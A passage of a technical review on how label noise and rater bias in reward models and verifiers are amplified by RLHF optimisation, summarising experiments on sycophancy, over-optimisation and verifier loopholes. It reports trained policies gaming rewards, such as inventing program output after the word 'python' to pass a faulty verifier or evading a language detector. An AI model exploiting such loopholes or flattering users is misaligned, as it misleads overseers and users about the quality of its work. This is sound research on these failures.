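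The explanation is the same as for random flips in comparisons. For images of a given digit, the wrong labels are spread over the nine other digits and pull the network in nine directions, while the correct labels all pull it in one. Rolnick and colleagues showed that with very large batches, uniform noise changes the size of the average training step but not its direction.

The amount of data needed also grows with noise in a similar way. Reaching 90% accuracy on MNIST took 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. Counting the random labels, the total rose from 22,000 examples to 510,000, a factor of 23. A square law like the one for comparisons predicts a factor of (51/11)², or about 21.

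Davis's critics replied that this robustness holds only while the correct label remains the most common one. Rolnick and colleagues had tested biased noise by training on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for every correct one and making certain wrong digits increasingly common. The noise ranged from all wrong digits being equally likely to the most common wrong digit being exactly as common as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise for almost the whole range, then dropped sharply when the two digits tied. The critics read the published curve as a fall from nearly 90% to about 50%, roughly the accuracy of choosing at random between the two most common labels.

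The experiment therefore supports the critics' condition, but it provides less evidence about raters than either side needs. No run goes beyond the tie, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where a wrong label is more common than the correct one. The noise also depends only on which digit an image shows, not on how the digit is written. If an annotator misreads every 1 written with a serif as a 7, wrong labels could outnumber correct ones among those images while remaining rare overall. Rolnick and colleagues state that they studied noise from a random process, not from an adversary.

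One of Davis's defenders pointed out that often mislabelling a digit in the same way is itself an error with a short description, so on Yudkowsky's account it should have done more damage. The reply was that the network may have learned the error in full. If 30% of the images of a 1 were labelled 7, a network that learned these labels perfectly would give each image of a 1 a 30% probability of being a 7 and a 70% probability of being a 1. It would still score 100%, because accuracy counts only the most probable label.

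This reply doesn't explain everything, since accuracy also declined somewhat under uniform noise, where the correct label was always the most common. That decline was probably due to limited data. But the reply does point to an important difference: a bias too weak to change the winning label doesn't affect a classifier's accuracy, whereas a reward model learns the whole gap. A 55% preference for length therefore adds 0.20 to the reward of every longer answer, including those that most raters would not have chosen.

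The margin for error is also smaller in comparisons. The right label can lead with 11% of the total when there are ten digits to choose from, but it needs more than half when there are only two answers. The dilution that Rolnick and colleagues used at α = 100 would leave 50.5% of comparisons correct, so a very slight bias among raters toward the wrong answer would reverse the result.

On some material, raters do seem to be wrong more often than right. The people who checked GPT-4's answers for Recchia and colleagues seem to have mostly accepted those answers, so on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, most of their labels were probably wrong too. A reward model fitted to such labels would tend to score convincing wrong answers above correct ones.

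Yudkowsky was thus right that fitting a model cannot remove systematic errors, and Davis was right that a network can tolerate a lot of error without learning the wrong answer. The harm a learned bias does also depends on how hard the policy then optimises against it.

### What reward models have learned from real raters

The Atari study tested noise, but it also contains an example of learned bias. Ibarz and colleagues told their annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators also tried to steer the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they rewarded hitting the ball more than scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart.

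In all three games, the reward model failed to match the true score, and the agents did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's labels. The steering may have helped in Beamrider, the one game where human feedback did better. The researchers attribute the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge partly to random mislabelling, so the effects of random and systematic error are not fully separated in that game.

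Language is harder to study because there is no game score, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people. The study varied one of five features at a time: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to tone that feature down, so that both versions had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset scored them.

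The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. This figure includes both random and systematic disagreement, and some of it comes from noise in the human votes. On sycophancy, for example, the models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs, yet chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did. A better measure of bias is the difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version, which averaged 20.5 percentage points across the five features.

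Part of this bias was traceable to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of two answers had a list structure, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time; the figure for jargon was 54.4%. Taken alone, those rates correspond to Bradley–Terry gaps of 0.64 and 0.18, so the preference for jargon was about as strong as the 55% preference for length in the worked example.

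People also preferred structure in the controlled pairs, where little else had changed, and the reward models' preferences differed from people's choices on only about 15% of those pairs. For structure, then, the models had learned something people do want, at least when comparing answers side by side. For jargon, the models' preferences went against the human majority on more than half of the pairs. A likely reason is that jargon in ordinary data often appears in answers that are better for other reasons, so when raters chose those answers for their content, the models also learned to reward the jargon.

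A reward model can acquire a bias that its raters never had. Across all five exaggerated features, the presence of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices in the controlled pairs and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. People mildly disliked the features, but the model's choices favored them fairly strongly. Better raters would not fix this, because the labels in these cases were not wrong.

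AI judges that compare answers directly had similar problems. The three tested (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues propose breaking the link between such features and winning answers in the data. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to exaggerate it. They then trained the reward model further on pairs in which the original winner was preferred to the rewrite, so the feature now appeared in losing answers. The average difference between models and people in how often they chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and overall disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

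Disagreement fell most on vagueness, by 22.8 points, and jargon, by 17.1, but only by 3.4 on length. The treatment overcorrected on structure and sycophancy, where the models had not favoured the feature more than people did. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. The method works when a developer already knows which feature is a problem and how much people like it, but a wrong guess can introduce a bias in the opposite direction.

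In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied the labels that a reward model does not reproduce. They compared an open reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of conversations released by Anthropic. Agreement with the human labels rose from 57% to 74%. On the remaining 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the answer that the rater had rejected, including 8% on which the model had agreed with the rater before training.

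Some of these failures may have occurred because the reward model averaged out the raters' errors. GPT-4 Turbo also judged which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. Where it saw a difference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the rater both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model disagreed both times. This pattern would appear if most labels in the second group were mistakes that the reward model had averaged out. But the two AI systems might also share a bias that the raters lack, as judges from different companies often do. Many of the pairs were also close calls, and on 73% of them GPT-4 Turbo saw no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

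Revel and colleagues also measured how much each feature of an answer contributed to its reward, holding 18 other features constant. Training on the human comparisons raised the contribution of harmlessness, a quality the developers wanted, from −0.85 to 2.09 points on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. It also lowered the contribution of eloquence, a matter of style, from 1.40 to 0.81.

Tone still affected the reward model's choices. The researchers had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style and kept those whose helpfulness and harmlessness appeared unchanged. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. When the rejected answer became more positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to preferring it rose by 12%. The effect on any one pair is small, but a policy can adopt a positive tone in every answer.

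### How far can a small bias move the inferred reward?

In the worked example, a small bias in the labels produced a small error in the reward, but that need not always hold. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for rewards inferred from demonstrations instead of comparisons. The learner assumes a model of how people act, usually that they are more likely to take better actions, and finds the reward that makes the observed actions most likely. Real people deviate from the assumed model, for example by misjudging the effects of gravity or giving too much weight to the near future.

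Their pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any limit on the KL divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour, however small, some bias within that limit makes the squared error in the inferred reward more than half the largest possible value. The error can be arbitrarily large if the range of possible rewards is unlimited.

The proof uses a bias placed where it does the most damage. The hypothetical person behaves as the learner's model assumes almost everywhere but greatly overvalues a few very narrow ranges of actions, and every recorded demonstration falls inside one of them. The ranges are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, yet the bias affects all of the learner's data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since a real bias would not line up so precisely with the actions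 in a dataset.

Their optimistic theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the probability of each action is strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. Roughly, the logarithm of that probability forms a single smooth hill as the parameters vary, with a curvature of at least c. In that case

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour

The length bias example nearly reaches this bound if we treat a comparison as a choice between two actions. The KL divergence between a 55% preference and the correct 50% is 0.005, and c is about 0.25, so the bound is 0.04. The actual squared error is 0.20², also 0.04. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the reward error requires cutting the divergence to about a quarter. The bound does not depend on the amount of data, so collecting more demonstrations does not tighten it.

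Hong and colleagues' simulations agreed with the optimistic theorem. They simulated people who underestimated chance or were short-sighted in simple grid worlds, and people who misjudged the strength of the engines in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They also built a policy that imitated ten human players, who tended to crash because they did not allow enough for gravity. As the assumed model came closer to this policy, the error in the inferred reward shrank, with no sign that a small discrepancy could cause a sudden failure.

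It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models. Hong and colleagues show that the log-concavity assumption can fail even in a simple navigation task, and there is no general reason to expect it to hold for a reward model with billions of parameters. The theorem also bounds the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, not the loss from acting on the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues chose that measure because in some environments even a slight difference between two rewards leads to a large difference in performance.

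## What does optimisation do to the errors left in a reward?

A reward model's errors stay the same while a policy trains against it. If the model scores long answers 0.20 too high at the first update, it still does so at the last. But the policy changes, and one that wrote long answers half the time may end up writing little else.

### How a small gap becomes a habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of this change for an idealised form of RLHF. The policy maximises its average reward minus a KL penalty with weight 1/β, so a larger β means a lighter penalty and stronger optimisation. The best policy under this objective reweights the outputs of the base model, the model that training started from:

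new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Now take any trait that an output either has or lacks, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. The share of outputs with the trait changes by

Cov(trait, exp(β × reward)) / E[exp(β × reward)]

where both terms refer to the base model's outputs. The denominator is always positive, so the trait spreads if it covaries positively with the weight and declines if it covaries negatively. It makes no difference why the trait earns more.

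Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to give long answers an extra 0.20 in reward. If long and short answers otherwise earn similar rewards, training multiplies the odds of a long answer by exp(0.20β). At β = 10 the multiplier is 7.4, which raises the share of long answers from 50% to 88%.

| β | Odds multiplied by | Trait that starts at 50% | Trait that starts at 1% |
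|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 25 | 148 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 50 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

At β = 1 the policy writes long answers 55% of the time, which matches the raters' mild preference for them. Under stronger optimisation, it writes them almost every time.

Random label flips counteract this only by weakening the optimisation as a whole. Flipping 20% of the labels cuts the fitted gap to 0.12, so at β = 10 long answers reach 77% instead of 88%. But the flips also shrink the gaps that reflect real quality, and a developer who raises β to recover the lost quality also restores the length bias.

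Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny bias can decide the outcome when answers are otherwise equal. If half of all answers are long and nothing else separates them, a long answer wins best-of-3 87.5% of the time and best-of-10 99.9% of the time, however small its advantage.

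Training can also make a trait rarer even when raters favour it in most comparisons. Suppose answers that agree with the user beat corrections 55% of the time in 95% of pairings, but lose 99% of the time in the other 5%, because a few corrections are excellent. The average reward gap is then 0.95 × 0.20 − 0.05 × 4.60 = −0.04, and training makes agreement rarer. But as β grows, the weight concentrates on the highest rewards, so sycophancy can rise even where agreement earns less on average if a few agreeable answers score very highly.

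Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions from test sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a hint of the user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average.

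They then applied best-of-N sampling to an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the model agreed with the mistake more often on the prompts where endorsement had earned more reward, and less often on the others. The researchers had measured the reward gaps on a different model's answers, so this was a fair test of the theory's prediction. The result also implies that optimisation should make a policy more truthful on most of these prompts. How large that majority is remains less certain, because the scored answers came from models told to agree or to correct, and models may answer differently without those instructions.

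Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop sycophancy from increasing. It subtracts a penalty λ from every answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × reward) among agreeing and correcting answers. If agreement earns a uniform 0.20 extra, λ is 0.20 and sycophancy stays at the base model's rate. The researchers proposed this method but did not train a model with it. It would need a detector for agreement with false beliefs, and they warn that training could exploit the detector's systematic errors.

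In the theory, amplification is also limited when optimisation is weak, as the first row of the table illustrates, or when the base model almost never shows the trait. The change in a trait's share contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is its share in the base model, and this factor is close to zero when the trait is very rare. A model that agrees with a false claim in 0.1% of its answers would do so in only 0.7% at β = 10, although the last column of the table shows that enough optimisation overcomes this protection. A trait can also spread without doing harm. For example, a policy loses no true reward by always writing long answers if they are as good as short ones.

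### When does true reward start to fall?

A trait does harm if the outputs with it are worse than the ones they replace. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The base model produces them with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. The reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is strongest in the worst answer, so the three score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It ranks the two common answers correctly but scores the rare bad one slightly above the best. Weighting the base probabilities by exp(β × reward) gives the following results.

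| β | Share of the worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 300 | 94% | 0.64 | 0.43 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces the middling answer with the best one, because the 0.14 gap between their scores is much larger than the 0.02 gap between the top two. Once the middling answer has almost disappeared, only the smaller gap is left to optimise, and it favours the worse of the top two answers. The measured score then keeps rising while true reward stalls or falls, which is called *over-optimisation*.

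Stopping early helps in this example because the overrated answer starts out rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two flawed rewards for the same five outputs. The average true reward starts at 0.31. When the largest errors were on rare outputs, it rose to 0.67 before falling to 0.40. When the largest error was on an already common output, it ended at 0.04, even with a method that could make only limited changes to the policy.

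Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured such curves systematically in language models. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers, always correctly, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured true reward at each distance from the initial policy. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and a and c as constants that depend on the reward model and the method, the results fitted

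best-of-n: true reward = d(a − c × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(a − c × log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data generally raised the peak. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not increase the true reward at any given distance. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

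These labels had no noise or bias relative to the true reward, so over-optimisation can occur without either. The error left by a limited sample and a small reward model is enough to cause it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also explain why independent random error in the reward would not produce a falling curve. Suppose the reward is the true reward plus noise, and both follow normal distributions and are independent of each other. Each extra point of reward then predicts

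Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

extra points of true reward. If the noise has four times the variance of the true reward, a policy gains 0.2 true points for every point it scores. Progress is slow but never reverses. The falling curves therefore imply errors of another kind, such as errors that grow larger on outputs unlike the training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as its measure of true reward, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

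*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* connects the amount of data to the amount of optimisation it can support. In its theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the base policy. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M. Ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats of divergence (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and going further risks over-optimisation. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward that best-of-N sampling reached followed the predicted √log M curve closely. The theory assumes that label errors are independent, so it does not cover raters who share a bias.

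### How random label noise becomes exploitable

Random noise in raters' labels can become a systematic error in the reward, because a reward model learns from one particular sample of labels. Suppose answers that end with a question are exactly as good as other answers. In 10,000 comparisons where only one answer ends with a question, chance might give those answers 50.8% of the wins. The reward model would then learn to add 0.03 to the reward of every answer that ends with a question, and would do so for as long as the developer uses it.

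One quirk of this size hardly matters, but a policy can exploit many at once. Suppose 1,000 independent features have no effect on quality, but the reward for each is typically off by 0.02 in either direction. At β = 10, the policy would gain about 1 point of reward by shifting slightly towards the favoured side of each feature, compared with only 0.08 points from the 0.20 length bias. If the features really are neutral, that gain raises the reward without improving quality, but some quirks will favour worse answers. More comparisons would shrink the quirks but not the length bias.

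Noise can become bias this way only if the reward model retains it. If a verifier makes new random errors on every check, no noise is retained, so it cannot become bias by this route.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found early evidence of the effect while building cheap substitutes for human annotators. One substitute was a single GPT-4 prompt, which labelled very consistently. Another was a pool of 13 prompts for three language models, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. They fitted reward models to comparisons on about 10,000 instructions and optimised a 7-billion-parameter model against those reward models.

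With labels from real people or from the noisy pool, the policy's win rate against a reference model rose and then fell as optimisation continued. With the single GPT-4 prompt, it kept rising. The researchers then tested the factors separately in best-of-n sampling and found that label noise accounted for most of the over-optimisation. Neither version without flipped labels over-optimised. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest at which over-optimisation appeared.

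The noise also mattered to human judges, who compared the policies' answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

| Source of training labels | Comparisons won, according to people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy pool of simulated annotators | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

However, this experiment was poorly suited to detecting bias. Human annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the pool of simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning on human feedback, the average answer grew from 278 characters to 683. The evaluators shared the annotators' preference for longer answers, so longer answers raised the measured quality whether or not they were better. Noise caused most of the over-optimisation that Dubois and colleagues could detect, but the effects of a bias shared by annotators and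 evaluators would have counted as an improvement.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, added the same 25% noise to the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They fitted five reward models to identical labels, changing only the random seed. In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, optimising the average of the five scores still led to over-optimisation, but optimising the lowest of the five did not. This suggests that the errors the policy exploited differed between the reward models, since optimising the lowest score gives no protection against an error that all five share. The result is encouraging for random noise but is little evidence about biased labels, which would push all five models in the same direction.

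### Why a low average error is not enough

Optimisation cannot turn a reward error that is small on every output into a large loss. If a reward model is never wrong by more than b on any output, a policy that maximises it loses at most 2b of true reward, because at worst the model overrates the output it ranks highest by b and underrates the truly best output by b.

Developers measure a reward model's average error on test data, but a low average can hide a large error on rare outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) rejected the assumption that the error is small everywhere because all their examples violated it. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race.

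In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) work out what a reward model's low average error guarantees about regret, the true reward a policy loses compared with the best available policy, here scaled from 0 to 1. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that data leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

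If the data cover every possible output, they are safe when ε is small enough. But Lukas Fluri explains in a summary of the paper that the tolerable ε is proportional to the probability of the rarest output in the data. A language model can write so many different answers that this probability is practically zero.

For a fixed ε, the results are negative. If a bad policy's outputs together make up less than ε of the data, a reward model can overrate all of them and still pass the test. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies with no outputs in common, every data distribution is unsafe, because the outputs of at least one policy must make up too small a share of the data. With an allowed error of 1%, 100 such policies are enough. Fluri's example is a chatbot that gives harmful answers in an unusual style, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. Few of these answers would appear in the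 data, and there are many possible styles.

A KL penalty makes rare outputs harder to reach, but Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem remains if every prompt has a bad answer that is sufficiently unlikely under the base model. Because outputs are weighted by exp(β × reward), an output with base probability q comes to dominate roughly when β times its excess reward is greater than ln(1/q). At β = 10, a one-in-10,000 output needs the reward error to give it an excess of 0.92. A one-in-a-million output is 100 times rarer but needs only 50% more, 1.38.

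These worst-case results show that a reward model with a low average error can be dangerous, but they don't estimate how often ordinary training produces such a model. An error's effect also depends on the path of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that, for the gradient methods developers use, some errors that change the ranking of policies are harmless or even helpful, while some that preserve it slow learning. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes stronger assumptions and guarantees a lower bound on the true improvement when the proxy reward has a known correlation with the true reward under the base policy, but the bound weakens as the policy moves away from that base.

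*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true reward plus an error, and shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model and gaining no true reward.

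Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t², so an error above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces such outputs once in 1,000 adds at least 10 points to its average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. The other 999 outputs stay the same, so true reward barely changes.

If true reward and error are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the outcome reverses and true reward grows without bound as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the scores appeared mostly light-tailed. A search for adversarial inputs to one of them found text that scored only about 1.9 points above average, and this text was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence. These results are somewhat reassuring about extreme errors, but the researchers think that real errors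 probably aren't independent of true reward, so the positive theorem may not apply. A reward with an upper limit, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, rules out the catastrophic case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises raising the probability of very rare outputs, also rules it out for a broad class of heavy tails.

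Everitt and colleagues show that even a more careful agent can't work out which rewards are false without some assumption about the errors. For any world with true rewards r, there is another with true rewards 1 − r in which the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both, so any true reward it gains in one world it loses in the other. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest possible regret.

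Regret can stay high even if the agent knows that at most two states give false rewards. The proof uses a case where the worst state appears to be the best and the best state appears to be the worst. An agent that tries to infer the true rewards still keeps returning forever to the state that appears best. With 100 unverified states, it loses 99% of the available reward.

Outside information can solve the problem. Suppose at most q states distort the agent's observations. The agent's average regret still falls to zero over time if it learns about each state from one location known to be reliable, or from more than 2q different locations, so that the majority is always right. This works for a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the agent is. Everitt and colleagues note that systematic human misjudgments probably need a different analysis.

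### What happens as training goes on?

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure the harm from false rewards over a whole training run. A learner attempts a task T times, and in each episode an adversary may distort the rewards or the way the environment responds. The total corruption C adds up the largest distortion possible in each episode. For tasks with a limited number of states and actions, their algorithm keeps total regret to the order of

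√T + C

ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the size of the task. The algorithm does not need to know C in advance, and an earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case. The √T term is the cost of learning from noisy but unbiased rewards.

If the adversary corrupts a fixed share of episodes, C grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds √T. The table shows this for the case where 1% of episodes have a distortion of size 1.

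| Episodes (T) | √T | C | Regret per episode, (√T + C)/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.011 |

Over 100 episodes, noise causes ten times as much loss as corruption, but over a million episodes it causes only a tenth as much. With longer training, the loss per episode from corruption stays at 0.01, while the loss per episode from noise falls almost to zero. This holds for an algorithm designed to resist corruption. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such guarantee, and the over-optimisation curves show that its performance can get worse with more training.

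The bound is a worst case, so it can overstate the harm from random errors in yes-or-no rewards. If a verifier flips 10% of its verdicts at random, good outputs still earn more reward on average, but C grows with T because the flips shift average rewards in every episode. For exploitable errors, the bound guarantees little. C depends on the largest distortion the policy could encounter, however rarely it does so, which means a verifier with one permanent loophole counts as corrupt in every episode. If the loophole turns a reward of 0 into 1, C is at least T, and the bound no longer rules out losing all the available reward.

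## What happens when models are trained on each kind of error?

In theory, fresh random errors mostly slow a policy's learning, while a recurring false positive gives it something to exploit. Researchers test this by adding one kind of error to a verifier they know is correct and training a policy on the corrupted rewards. They then use the original verifier to measure how often the policy is right.

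### Both kinds of error on one task

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on the same task, adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers (for example, 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133). A program can generate as many of these problems as training needs and check the answers exactly. They trained two base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo3-7B, and set the difficulty so that both started at roughly 20% accuracy and could reach about 90% with a correct verifier. Each update used four answers to each of 64 problems.

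They gave the verifier one error pattern at a time, then tested the trained models on 500 new problems.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 20% of right answers | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
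| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack that layout | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a common formula layout, the policy stopped using that layout and then learned as usual. Even a verifier that rejected every English answer, and so almost every right answer at first, only caused a longer delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

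Systematic false positives did much more harm. With the 10% tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about the 50th update. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so the policy had almost no signal to learn from and its accuracy stalled. Accuracy did not collapse, because getting close to the true value still requires most of the arithmetic.

The two trigger words had very different results because each led the policy to answer in a different way. With "Certainly", the policy opened with the word and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. With "python", it wrote something that looked like a program and invented the output. The verifier accepted the "python" answers anyway, so the policy unlearned the arithmetic.

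The "python" runs collapsed even though the verifier's false-positive rate was very low at the start of training. The broad pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses held across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Why some false positives cause a collapse

To predict which triggers are dangerous, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. They sample answers from the policy, compute each answer's advantage with the correct verifier, and average over the answers that contain t:

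C(t) = average true advantage of the answers that contain t

Suppose two of eight answers are right. GRPO then gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If a phrase appears in both right answers and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is about +0.6. If it appears only in wrong answers, the value is about −0.6. The value is positive when the phrase tends to accompany good work and negative when it tends to accompany bad work.

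The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. The outcome depended on the phrase's conditional advantage and on how often the model used it before training.

| Trigger phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
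| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

The first two phrases are a normal part of written solutions, so they became more common as correct answers did, until nearly everything passed and accuracy stopped improving. "Reason step by" came from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was less common. Training on correct answers made it even rarer, and the loophole did no harm.

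Each of these phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the initial answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about loopholes that a policy reaches once in a million attempts. A Qwen model further trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" during its run, so that loophole had no effect and the model learned about as well as with a correct verifier.

Some triggers are also hard to produce on purpose. When the verifier accepted any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and training was only delayed.

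A loophole does less harm when it works only some of the time. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 updates. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the word, possibly because a policy that gets 90% of its sums right earns more reward than one that relies on a trigger that works only 80% or 50% of the time.

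A verifier that makes fewer mistakes can also be worse for training. Egashira and colleagues halved a verifier's tolerance for near misses, so that it accepted wrong answers only above the true value or only below it. On any fixed set of answers, this one-sided verifier accepts fewer wrong ones than the two-sided verifier, but training with it produced worse models, especially with OLMo. With a two-sided tolerance, a policy with unreliable arithmetic is most likely to be rewarded if it aims for the true value, which is in the middle of the accepted range. With a one-sided tolerance, the true value is at the edge of the range, so the policy is more likely to be rewarded if it aims too high or too low, depending on which side is accepted.

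Occasional access to a correct verifier helped much more with plateaus than with collapse. When every tenth update used the correct verifier, training was delayed but no longer plateaued. With the "python" trigger, the same schedule slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it required using the correct verifier for every second update.

In most of these runs, the policy kept producing the trigger. Once every answer contains the trigger, the faulty verifier rewards all answers equally and no longer influences training, so the policy learns only from updates that use the correct verifier.

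### Random errors alone

Rad and colleagues tested their theory that the sign of J determines the direction of learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipped the test suite's verdicts. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates, with no KL penalty. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
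|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

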